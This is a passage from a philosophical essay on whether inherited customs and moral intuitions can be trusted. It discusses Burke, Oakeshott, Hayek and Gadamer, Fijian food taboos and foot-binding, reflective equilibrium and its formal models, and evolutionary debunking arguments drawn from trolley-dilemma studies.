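Nadia probably learned to put an injured neighbour first from her parents and the people around her. McDowell's account of moral judgement relies on people with a shared way of life noticing the same things, but people can share a bad way of life. Burke and several later writers argue that there is reason to trust what earlier generations hand down, because long-established customs contain knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

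### Burke's bank

The best-known defence of this view is Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke, a British politician, had sympathised with the American revolutionaries, but the French ones horrified him because they wanted to rebuild a whole society from principles such as the rights of man. He thought each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". The law is an example, since over centuries it has fitted general principles of justice to an endless variety of disputes.

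Burke defends prejudice partly because it supplies the feeling that makes people act. Someone who knows a good argument for honesty may still hesitate when a lie would be convenient, whereas someone brought up to find lying shameful refuses at once. Burke therefore thinks that people who discover the wisdom in a prejudice should keep the prejudice as well as the reason. He also thinks constant change is itself harmful, because parents can't teach a child what their society honours if its standards will have changed by the time the child grows up. Burke allows reform, but says people should approach the faults of the state as they would the wounds of a father.

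The point about motivation is plausible, but it applies to bad prejudices as well as good ones. A few pages before defending prejudice, Burke mocks a convert to Judaism with jibes about the synagogue's hoarded money and the thirty pieces of silver that Judas took for betraying Jesus. That prejudice was old and widespread, two qualities Burke gives as reasons to cherish a prejudice, so he needs some other way to exclude it. He speaks of "just prejudice" but doesn't explain there how to recognise it.

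The comparison with a bank is also incomplete, because a bank's capital grows only if people pay in. If each generation merely copies the last, a belief held by a million people has no more support than it had when one person held it. Burke says thinkers who look for the wisdom in a prejudice seldom fail to find it, which should make us suspicious, since clever people can find a rationale for almost anything. Locke had complained of the same habit, and the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought appeals to custom and sentiment only disguised people's likes and dislikes.

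### What the cookery book leaves out

People may overlook inherited knowledge because so little of it is written down. In *Rationalism in Politics*, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947) distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can put into rules and learn from a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains technique, but cooks learn the rest by working alongside other cooks. Scientists also learn from their teachers to sense when a method is leading them astray, although the teachers may never have put this into words. Oakeshott thinks every activity requires both kinds of knowledge, and he uses "Rationalism" for the belief that only technical knowledge is really knowledge.

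A moral rule such as "tell the truth" can be written down, like a recipe in a cookery book. People probably learn how to tell a friend that her novel is bad, and when to wait a week before doing so, from tactful people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016), Oakeshott regarded rules as "abridgments" of customs and skills. If he is right, people who reject custom in favour of principles are relying on a summary of custom that leaves a lot out. Oakeshott also worried about what people do with a single principle. *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the paradoxes* (Laursen, 2013) quotes his warning that people eager for justice come to forget charity.

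A cook's skill has an independent test, because other people eat the food, but moral skill may not. A slave-owner could spend a lifetime learning to run a plantation, and become a shrewd judge of when to bend its rules, without learning that slavery was wrong. Oakeshott's list of Rationalist projects includes votes for women, alongside a world state and the revival of Gaelic. Generations of politicians had governed without women's votes, and their experience did not show most of them what was wrong with that.

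### Rules that nobody designed

In *The Fatal Conceit*, the economist Friedrich Hayek explains how customs could improve without anyone understanding them. In his account, different groups happened to follow different moral practices, and some practices spread because they led to "the comparative increase of population and wealth" of the groups that followed them. Suppose one group lets its members cheat outsiders, while another makes its members keep their bargains with everyone. Merchants will prefer to deal with the honest group, which will then be able to feed more people, even if its members find the rule a nuisance and can't explain what it is for. Hayek believed that many of the rules behind modern civilisation spread this way, and that socialists were wrong to think they could design better ones.

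This would explain why the rules exist, but it wouldn't justify them. A group can grow rich by enslaving its neighbours, and its population can rise because women have no say in how many children they bear. Hayek accepted that there was no reason to expect selection to make people happy. He defended the rules on the grounds that abandoning them would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death. This argument from consequences needs the premise that mass starvation is bad, which is hard to deny but can't be derived from the history of the rules.

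Hayek's account also gives little help with particular decisions. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review that recommends the book as required reading, says it is not very helpful in deciding how to act while cultural evolution continues.

### Why nobody starts from nothing

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1975), in *Truth and Method*, makes the more general claim that all understanding involves prior judgements. In German legal language, a prejudice was a provisional verdict that a court gave before its final one, and it could turn out to be right or wrong. Gadamer argues that the Enlightenment narrowed the word to mean a judgement without foundation, and that its demand to overcome all prejudices was itself a prejudice. His example is René Descartes, who set out to rebuild knowledge by accepting nothing he could doubt. Descartes exempted morality and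 followed a provisional code, because he had to decide how to behave before the new system was ready.

Gadamer also argues that accepting authority can be reasonable. A patient who trusts a doctor has judged that the doctor knows more. Similarly, people act reasonably when they preserve a tradition, although this attracts less attention than changing it.

Gadamer writes that critical reason must overcome countless illegitimate prejudices. Wachterhauser (2009), in *Prejudice, Reason and Force*, stresses that Gadamer was describing the limits of all human knowledge rather than defending parochial opinions. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas have nonetheless read him as an opponent of the Enlightenment. *Between Enlightenment and Romanticism* (2014) rejects that reading, but argues that Gadamer's account of tradition falls short of his own earlier ideal of reasoning through dialogue.

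If Gadamer is right, revolutionaries have prejudices too, so his argument gives no reason to prefer old judgements to new ones. It does count against anyone who hopes to choose axioms without relying on judgements they already hold. Burke's point about motivation doesn't favour old judgements either, because parents would have to teach even a fully derived morality to their children until it became a habit. The case for presuming that old customs are sound therefore depends on something like Hayek's causal account, and on whether what makes a custom spread also makes it good.

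### How a custom could become reliable

A custom can store experience only if people do things in different ways, since otherwise there is nothing to select from. They must also copy those who do well more often than those who do badly. This has to continue for many generations in an environment that stays much the same, so that what worked for earlier generations still works.

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, describe how ordinary learners could bring this about without knowing why a custom works. Children first learn from their parents, who are close at hand and want them to do well. Later they compare what they have learned with what successful and respected people do, and sometimes change their own practices. If everyone copied only their parents, mistakes would usually build up over the generations. Theoretical models suggest that a small fraction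 of learners can correct these mistakes by copying admired people.

### Food taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich looked for this process in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Large fish there can contain ciguatera toxins, which can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. Acute symptoms lasted about a week on average, and other symptoms about a month.

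The researchers asked mothers which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Over 87 per cent said that they avoided moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle during pregnancy, all of which can be toxic. Fewer than 5 per cent avoided staples such as yams. Henrich and Henrich then took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women had fish poisoning at different times:

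| Period | Poisonings per woman per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Pregnant | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

Early sickness puts many women off all fish, so the last 28 weeks of pregnancy are a fairer test than the whole pregnancy. The rate was about 30 per cent below normal in those weeks and about 60 per cent below normal during breastfeeding.

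On average, the women spent 2.7 years of their lives pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explain the whole difference in rates, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women over a lifetime. A woman who ignored them would probably notice nothing wrong, and neither would her daughter. It would be almost impossible to discover the pattern from one life, but the villagers' customs fit it closely.

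Henrich and Henrich also asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, nearly a third from elders, and almost a quarter from "wise women". Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. Villagers largely agreed about who the wise women were, and one person received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else. Older women and those with a reputation for knowing about medicinal plants received more nominations. We would expect this pattern if people learn mainly from their families and then check with someone they respect.

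The study doesn't prove that the taboos prevent poisoning. It relies on women's memories, and nearly all the women observed the main taboos, so it had no comparison group. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding might explain the lower rates. But breastfeeding women reported craving fish and needed more food, which should have made poisoning more common. The study also can't show the taboos evolving, though they seem to be old. In the 1930s an anthropologist recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels, under the same Fijian name, at the other end of the country.

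Some of the taboos seem useless. Between 13 and 37 per cent of women avoided foods such as octopus, freshwater eel and meat from land animals during pregnancy. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but villagers think of them as similar to morays, and Henrich and Henrich suspect that some women extended the moray taboo to them. A girl who learned both taboos from her mother could not tell from the taboos alone which eel was dangerous.

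The useful taboos contain knowledge about how to avoid poisoning a child, but people didn't need them to learn that poisoning a child is bad. A toxicologist could now derive the main taboos from the axiom that parents shouldn't endanger their children and some facts about fish. The study therefore suggests that people who reasoned from a sound axiom without those facts would have done worse than people who followed the taboos they inherited, but it doesn't show that values can't be derived.

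### Bitter cassava

Someone who experimented with ways to improve the preparation of bitter cassava could do serious harm, because the root, a staple food in much of the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. Henrich and Henrich cite cassava processing as another custom that protects people from toxins. In parts of the Amazon, people scrape, grate and wash the roots, then let the pulp stand for a day or more before baking it. This is hard work, and the purpose of each step is not obvious.

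A cook who skipped a step in processing cassava might produce a meal that tasted fine and made nobody ill that day. But eating poorly processed cassava for weeks can cause konzo, a permanent weakness or paralysis of the legs. Outbreaks in Africa have followed droughts and wars, when hungry people cut the processing short. An intelligent person who tested each step on a few meals might conclude that much of the work was unnecessary.

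Maize is a similar case. Native American cooks added lye, ash or lime to it, which releases niacin that the body can't otherwise use. When maize spread to parts of southern Europe and the American South, many people adopted the crop without the custom. Some of the poor who lived mainly on maize developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin.

### Foot-binding

Badly processed cassava makes people ill whatever they believe about it. Many customs don't face a test like this, and some have lasted because of what people believed. For hundreds of years, until the early twentieth century, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. A mother usually began when the girl was about five to eight, folding the smaller toes under the sole and wrapping the foot tightly to stop it growing normally. This was extremely painful, often led to infection, and made walking difficult for life.

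Foot-binding met all the conditions for a reliable custom. Practices varied, because Manchu women and most Hakka women didn't bind their feet. It began among the elite, and other families copied them. It continued for centuries while the rules of marriage and family life stayed fairly stable. Girls learned it from their mothers and grandmothers, who mostly wanted them to do well, just as the women in Fiji did.

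The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that foot-binding survived because, once respectable families expected a bride to have bound feet, parents who refused risked leaving their daughter unmarried. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 to a daughter and the harm from binding takes away 4. If everyone else binds, a girl with bound feet gets 6 and a girl with natural feet gets 0. If nobody binds, every girl can marry just as well and gets 10. All the girls would be better off without the custom, but no family can help its daughter by giving it up alone. A mother who copied the most successful families would bind her daughter's feet, because all of them did.

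The girl's family may also have profited. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have argued that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork that brought in money. If so, families who copied successful households would have spread the custom even though it harmed the girls.

### What defenders can answer

Harmful customs can last for many centuries, even if competition between groups eventually removes them, as Hayek's defenders could argue. A custom that harms half the population need not make a group poorer or smaller. China was one of the richest societies in the world for much of the time that foot-binding lasted.

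Burke's defenders do better to claim only a presumption in favour of custom, which evidence of harm can defeat. They can add that the reformers who ended foot-binding appealed to other inherited values, including parents' love for their children. This is a fair point, but the pain had been obvious to every mother from the beginning. Families lacked a way to stop without ruining their daughters' marriage prospects, and Burke's advice to change things cautiously would not have given them one. In the late nineteenth century, reform societies persuaded many families to pledge both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In some districts the custom disappeared within a generation.

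The presumption in favour of inherited customs should be stronger for some than for others. A taboo on eating moray eels can protect people from poisoning regardless of what others believe, but foot-binding helped a girl marry only because other people expected it. When the benefit of following a custom comes entirely from other people's expectations, its survival shows that it is hard to abandon, but not that it is better than the alternatives. A custom also deserves less trust when the people it hurts, such as children or slaves, have no say in whether it continues.

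### When the environment changes

Even a custom that worked well for centuries deserves much less trust if the danger it guarded against disappears. If the Fijian villagers got a cheap and reliable test for toxic fish, the taboos would deprive pregnant women of good food for no reason. In a region without police, a reputation for taking revenge may protect a herder's animals, but where the courts work well, the same custom mostly gets people killed. Custom is also a poor guide to problems too new for anyone to have learned from the results, such as what a divorcing couple should do with their frozen embryos.

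A defender can reply that people often don't know what a custom is for, so they can't tell whether the relevant part of the environment has changed. This is a good reason to investigate before abandoning a custom and to compare the harm each mistake would do. A family that keeps processing harmless cassava wastes some time, but one that stops processing poisonous cassava may be crippled. With foot-binding, by contrast, keeping the custom was certain to cripple someone.

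Investigating a custom is useful only if the investigation can find that the custom has no good purpose. The thinkers Burke described seldom failed to find wisdom in a prejudice. Henrich and Henrich looked for dangers that would explain the Fijian taboos and found one for the moray eel but none for the freshwater eel.

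## Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

The Fijian villagers could find out which of their taboos are useful by testing fish for toxins. No such test exists for moral judgements, so people test them against principles. They also test principles against judgements, as Hurka did with Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence. People reach reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their principles and judgements to each other until the two agree.

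### From rules of logic to rules of justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain what justifies rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics, according to *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024). Goodman thought that people should change a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. For example, "whatever is true of every part is true of the whole" sounds reasonable until someone uses it to argue that a team of excellent players must be an excellent team. Conversely, many people infer from a run of heads that tails is due, but give up this inference once they understand probability. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular, but he didn't think the circle was vicious.

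In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls looked for principles that would yield the verdicts that reasonable, well-informed people reach when they are calm and have nothing to gain. These people had to reach their verdicts without consciously applying a principle, since otherwise a match would show very little. If they found that a principle conflicted with one of their verdicts and decided that the verdict was wrong, Rawls also counted that in the principle's favour.

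*A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, or what religion they would have. Rawls hoped eventually to derive the principles from this imagined choice with the rigour of a "moral geometry", though he admitted that his own reasoning fell far short of that. The axioms of this geometry describe the conditions of the choice, and Rawls didn't claim that they were self-evident. If the resulting principles allowed religious persecution, for example, he would let us change the conditions and derive the principles again. So although the principles are derived from the conditions, people decide whether to accept the conditions partly by looking at the principles.

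The method usually starts from what Rawls called considered judgements. People make these when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer, as Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*. A considered judgement can be about a single case or a first principle. Rawls thought even our firmest convictions, such as the belief that racial discrimination is unjust, were only "provisional fixed points".

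### A kidney and a suit

Suppose that after staying with her neighbour, Nadia wonders what principle explains why she had to. She tries "anyone who can prevent a death ought to do so". Then she learns that a stranger will die without one of her kidneys. The principle requires her to donate it. Nadia thinks it would be admirable to donate but not wrong to refuse, and she is surer of this than of her new principle. She changes the principle to "anyone who can prevent a death with little sacrifice ought to do so", which still explains why she had to stay.

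Nadia is also about to buy an expensive suit, and the same money would save a child's life abroad if she gave it to charity. She has always thought that people may spend their money on clothes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a case like this, which derives from Peter Singer, and sets out three claims that all seem right at first:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
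2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

The claims are inconsistent, but logic doesn't settle which one to give up. Nadia first looks for a difference. She imagines a button that would rescue a drowning child in another country but ruin her suit, and thinks she ought to press it, so distance doesn't seem to matter. Other people could give to the charity instead of her, but if six people were standing round a pond doing nothing, she would still have to wade in. She can't find a difference, so she gives up the second claim and decides she ought to donate the money.

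Nadia changed her principle because of the kidney case, then changed her judgement about the suit to fit the new principle. She may have to keep revising, because there will be another child to save next week, and someone who applied the principle to every purchase would give away almost everything, which is a large cost. If she changes the principle to limit the total cost over a lifetime, it may allow her some suits after all. Someone who was surer of the second claim could have kept it, rejected the third instead, and continued looking for a difference.

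Professional philosophers change their minds in this way too. Judith Jarvis Thomson once argued that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. She later decided that the bystander may not, because he is not obliged to give up his own life to save the five, and so may not make someone else give up theirs. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs her argument as an application of the method.

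### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their existing judgements, making only minor corrections to them. At best this gives them a tidy description of what they already think. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and argument, but Rawls doubted anyone could.

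The philosopher Norman Daniels added that background theories should have some independent support. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and defends a principle to that effect by arguing that people are never responsible for their choices. If they deny responsibility only because of that conviction, the theory gives the principle no extra support. Someone who denied responsibility because of evidence about how the brain works would have an independent argument.

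### Why mathematicians accept an axiom

Locke hoped to make ethics as certain as geometry. In *Moral Epistemology*, Clarke-Doane (2014) argues that mathematicians themselves rely on something like reflective equilibrium when they choose axioms. His example is the axiom of Replacement in set theory, the theory in which mathematicians usually formulate the rest of mathematics. The axiom states that if a definable rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set.

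Mathematicians use the axiom of Replacement to extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first number after all the whole numbers is called ω, and after it come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A rule can assign ω + n to each whole number n, and Replacement implies that the results form a set. From this set we can construct ω + ω, the next number after all of them. The existence of this number seems plausible to people who understand the question. Clarke-Doane says Replacement is not self-evident, but is plausible because it lets us prove things like this, much as a law of physics becomes plausible by predicting what we observe. Replacement also implies that there are vastly larger infinities, which some people may find hard to believe in. They then have to give up either the axiom or their doubts.

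Some set theorists would say that Replacement has more support than this, because it seems natural that a collection no larger than a set should itself be a set. But that idea isn't obviously true either, and Clarke-Doane finds disagreement even about simpler axioms. The mathematician Edward Nelson, for example, rejected the axiom that every whole number has a successor. Almost nobody denies that 1 + 1 = 2 or that burning babies for fun is wrong, but neither claim helps much in deciding which general theory is right.

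The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Morality Isn’t Logical* (2012), contrasts mathematical proofs with moral arguments in a way that seems to favour Locke's view of mathematics. Once people have checked a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that someone will prove the opposite, whereas the conclusion of a moral argument may always be reversed by another argument. Dai adds that someone might reach entirely different moral conclusions by considering the same arguments in a different order or mood.

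Dai is right about proofs, but a valid derivation in ethics, such as the computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument, is just as final. People can still reject its axioms, as they can in mathematics. In the discussion below the post, Dai gives "Which sets really exist?" as another question that may be impossible to reason about carefully. In practice, mathematicians can usually leave this question open and prove what follows from each set of axioms, but Nadia has to decide whether to stay with her neighbour. Knowing what she ought to do if a certain principle is true doesn't help her much.

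The comparison with physics also has a weakness, which Ash and Clarke-Doane discuss in *Intuition and Observation*. Scientists largely agree about the observations a theory has to explain, but mathematicians disagree about the intuitions their axioms are supposed to fit. For example, the axiom of Choice allows us to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. It implies that any two sets are either the same size or one is larger, which seems right. But it also implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together to make two balls, each as large as the first. One could conclude that the axiom is false, or that our intuitions about space are unreliable.

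Ash and Clarke-Doane infer that mathematics resembles philosophy in this respect, and that each subject has some disagreements with no single right answer. The comparison therefore helps answer someone who trusts mathematics but dismisses ethics because ethics has no proofs, though it doesn't make ethics any more certain.

### A formal model

If someone's principles and judgements conflict, it is often unclear how much weight each should get. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model that makes this trade-off explicit. A simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the statements they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model gives each combination a score:

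Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

- Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the person's current commitments.
- Systematicity is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications.
- Faithfulness measures how far the person has kept their original commitments.

Each measure has a maximum of 1, and the weights a, s and f add up to 1. The computer chooses the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process always stops because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls.

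In one example there are two possible principles, P and Q, and five verdicts, numbered 3 to 7. P implies 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 6. Q implies 5, 6 and 7 but contradicts 4. The person starts by accepting all five verdicts, which are consistent with each other but don't fit either principle. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. There are then two equally good results:

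| Principle adopted | Verdicts kept | Verdict reversed | Verdict dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Q | 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 3 |

Both results score about 0.99. If the person kept all five verdicts and treated each as a separate principle, the score would be only 0.82. Ross would probably object that the model sacrifices two sound judgements to get a neat theory. But this result depends on giving systematicity more than five times the weight of faithfulness. If we swap those two weights, the best-scoring combination keeps all five verdicts, although its theory contradicts one of them. The model requires an equilibrium to be consistent, so the person has no equilibrium with the swapped weights.

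The philosopher Richard Brandt criticised reflective equilibrium for being too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues correctly reply that this depends on the weights, but the model doesn't determine which weights are right.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random sets of commitments. In 95 per cent of cases, it reached the highest score possible from that starting point. With 500 random sets of weights, the figure was 88 per cent. This shows that adjusting theory and commitments in turn usually gets a high score, but not that the highest-scoring verdicts are true. The figures may not hold more generally. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model and three variants under many more conditions, but could draw no general conclusion about performance because the results depended so much on details such as the weights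 and the number of statements.

### Whether people end up agreeing

Beisbart and colleagues give three other examples with the same two principles, and in all three the person adopts P. One of them starts by accepting both Q and verdict 4, which contradict each other, and then gives up Q to resolve the conflict. So people with different starting points sometimes converge, while the person who accepted all five verdicts could adopt either principle.

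In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) are more pessimistic about agreement. In their model, ten simulated people consider a series of cases, each described by a list of features. Each person's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, the person can change the central case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or postpone the decision.

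When the ten people started with different rules and had little else in common, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even when they started with the same rule. The more cases they had intuitions about, the more they diverged, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. They tended to agree only if they also had similar habits for resolving conflicts, considered the cases in the same order and agreed on which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

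However, the people in this model never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so the order of the cases matters more for them than for someone who can go back, as Nadia did when she changed her mind about the suit. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that they would agree more often if they did. Still, real people don't always correct for the order of the cases. Knight cites a study in which it influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

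T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, answers that we don't have to regard everyone who reaches an equilibrium as justified. If two people disagree, they can retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged and whether one of them made a mistake. Nadia might discover that her friend kept the second claim because he had never thought of the button. If neither can find a mistake, Scanlon thinks we may have to accept that both views are justified. That seems reasonable for a theory of justification, but it doesn't help two people who have to agree on a single law.

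### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Brandt also objected that a person's confidence in a judgement is no reason to think it credible. If someone's starting judgements are all prejudices, making them consistent may produce only a coherent fiction. A slave-owner, for example, could have found principles that fitted everything he believed about his slaves.

Defenders reply that this is mainly a problem for the narrow version. In the wide version, the slave-owner must also consider arguments against slavery, evidence about the abilities of the people he enslaves, and any research showing that the causes of his judgements had nothing to do with their truth. He probably believes that nobody should suffer for something they can't help, and that belief could lead him to revise his others. But if a man had no judgement that conflicted with slavery, even after considering all the arguments,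 the method would give him no reason to abandon slavery. Knight compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The comparison is fair, but in making it Knight concedes that the method can't guarantee a good result.

Rawls's advice to discard judgements in which we have little confidence could make the problem worse. Knight describes someone with far-right views who vaguely feels that equality matters. If they discard that feeling because they aren't confident about it, they lose the judgement most likely to correct their other views. It seems better to include hesitant judgements and see whether they survive.

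Singer complained that the wide version is close to vacuous, because whenever a critic finds a reason to distrust some judgements, defenders can add that reason to the list of things to consider. Scanlon largely accepts this, but points out that the method still rules out treating any class of principles or judgements as justified before the process begins, and excluding any class of considered judgements from it. So someone who treats an axiom as beyond revision, or who refuses to test a custom against principles, is not using the method.

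### Reflection without moral facts

People who believe in moral facts can regard their intuitions as evidence about those facts, much as measurements are evidence about the world. Carlsmith asks why anyone who doesn't believe in moral facts should bother adjusting their principles and judgements to each other. They could just do whatever seems right in each case, which would fit their intuitions perfectly. One of his friends, who believes in moral facts, takes the three claims about the suit very seriously but said he wouldn't if he stopped believing in moral facts. Carlsmith notes that a slave-owner could also have done whatever seemed right to him, but someone who denies moral facts still has to explain in what sense the slave-owner would have been mistaken.

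One common answer is that some people like their values to be consistent. Carlsmith objects that consistency would then be one preference among many, weighed against a preference for new suits, whereas people who do moral philosophy treat it as a requirement. He is also dissatisfied with the answer that inconsistent preferences make people vulnerable to money pumps. That threat seems remote for Nadia, who could rescue every drowning child she met and still buy a suit each year without letting anyone drain her bank account.

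Carlsmith thinks of ethics as a very general way of deciding what to do, which suggests a better answer. If there are no moral facts, Nadia can't be trying to find out which of the three claims is true, but she still has to decide whether a child's distance from her should determine whether she helps. She may decide that it should, but before she compared the pond with the charity, she was letting distance determine whether she helped without noticing.

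## Whether the axioms escape the history they are meant to correct

Nadia gave up a lifelong belief about buying clothes because it conflicted with a principle about saving lives. That makes sense only if the principle deserves more trust than the belief. But if evolution and upbringing distort people's ordinary moral judgements, they may also affect which axioms people find convincing.

### Nietzsche's charge

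In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche says philosophers pretend to have reached their opinions by pure reasoning. He thinks they start from a prejudice, usually "their heart's desire abstracted and refined", and find arguments for it afterwards. He calls the mathematical form of Spinoza's philosophy "hocus-pocus" meant to frighten off critics, and he accuses Kant of hypocrisy in arguing for the categorical imperative. In Nietzsche's view, every great philosophy so far has been an unintended autobiography.

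Locke complained about people who defend fashionable opinions, but Nietzsche's targets include the people who write the axioms. Sidgwick doesn't fit Nietzsche's charge very well, because he badly wanted duty and self-interest to agree and still published his conclusion that he couldn't show they did. However, he was a clergyman's son, and the principle of benevolence he found self-evident is close to "love your neighbour as yourself".

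Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, considers a similar charge against Karl Marx, whose views on alienation supposedly came from a painful skin disease. Marx gave reasons for his views, and a diagnosis doesn't refute those reasons. But Kahane adds that reasons eventually run out, and that the origin of a belief matters most when they do. Origins are therefore especially important for axioms. An axiom can be supported by its fit with people's judgements about cases, but any distortion in those judgements then affects the axiom too.

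A debunking argument clearly works against a woman who forms her beliefs by tossing a coin, and she would have to give them up once she realised what she had done. But the argument works only if the cause of a belief leaves no room for better influences, such as evidence. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more talented musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity, because he had evidence for it. Even when a debunking argument works, it doesn't show that the belief is false, since a coin can land on the right answer.

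### The stranger on the footbridge

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer use a selective version of this argument against moral rules that conflict with utilitarianism. They rely on people's reactions to two dilemmas, which *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) reproduces in Greene's wording. In the first, you are driving a runaway trolley towards five workmen and can save them only by steering onto a track where you will kill one. In the second, you are on a footbridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off it so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of steering and disapprove of pushing, though each kills one person and saves five.

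A Kantian might say that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him merely as a means. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, answers with a case in which the trolley can be diverted onto a loop that leads back to the five, and the stranger is lying on the loop. His body would stop the trolley. Diverting it uses him as a means too, but most people think it would be right.

Greene explains the difference by human history. People's ancestors could kill one another with their hands for a very long time, so humans evolved a strong aversion to violence of that kind. Killing with a switch is too recent to have produced one. The selective argument then runs as follows:

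1. People think it wrong to push the stranger because of an evolved emotional aversion to violence at close quarters.
2. Evolution produced that aversion for reasons that had nothing to do with moral truth.
3. Their reaction is therefore no evidence that pushing him is wrong.
4. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason.
5. People should therefore rely on that judgement and push the stranger.

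Line 4 is essential, because without it the argument might discredit both judgements. In a passage that Hauskeller (2015) quotes, Singer allows that it may rest on an intuition, but calls this a "rational intuition".

### What the dilemma studies found

Greene and colleagues published their first brain-imaging study in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people answered 60 dilemmas, some of which weren't about morality. Singer reports that areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered harming someone directly. Those who approved of such harm also took longer to answer than those who rejected it. Greene proposed that they had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

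The difference in response times turned out to be misleading. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the proposed action. In one, an architect could get rid of an unpleasant boss by pushing him off a building. Killing the boss would save nobody, so a quick "no" is no evidence about how people reject utilitarian answers.

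Greene and colleagues had already run a better test in 2008, in which 82 people answered dilemmas with and without a distracting task. The task added about three-quarters of a second to answers that favoured the greater good and did not slow the others, but people favoured the greater good no less often. In 2016 Gustav Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed their moral judgements. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer under pressure and then let them reconsider. Most of those who finally chose the greater good had chosen it straight away.

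There is better evidence that physical force matters. In another experiment from 2009, Greene's group changed the way in which the stranger falls:

| How the stranger falls | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 63% |

In 2022 an international team tested the effect of physical force again, with 27,502 people in 45 countries, and found it in every group of cultures they compared.

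These studies give some support to line 1 of the selective argument and very little to line 4. People do react to physical force, but those who favour the greater good often seem to do so as intuitively as anyone else. Even if they did have to reason their way to that answer, taking longer wouldn't make it right, because a person can reason slowly and still dismiss a good objection.

Berker argues that the brain scans are irrelevant to the argument. To discount people's reaction to pushing, Greene and Singer need the premise that it doesn't matter morally whether someone kills by hand or with a switch. That premise is a moral intuition, and anyone who accepts it can discount the reaction without knowing which part of the brain produces it.

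This is right about the scans, but it undervalues experiments like the one with the trapdoor. Someone may sincerely believe she objects to using the stranger as a means, when she would have approved if a switch had dropped him onto the track. That would also use him as a means, so her principle can't explain the difference. An experiment can therefore show that people are responding to something they consider irrelevant. But the trapdoor result doesn't discredit everyone who refuses to push, because 37 per cent of people did not approve of the trapdoor either, and physical force can't explain their answer.

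### Whether evolution could have produced impartial benevolence

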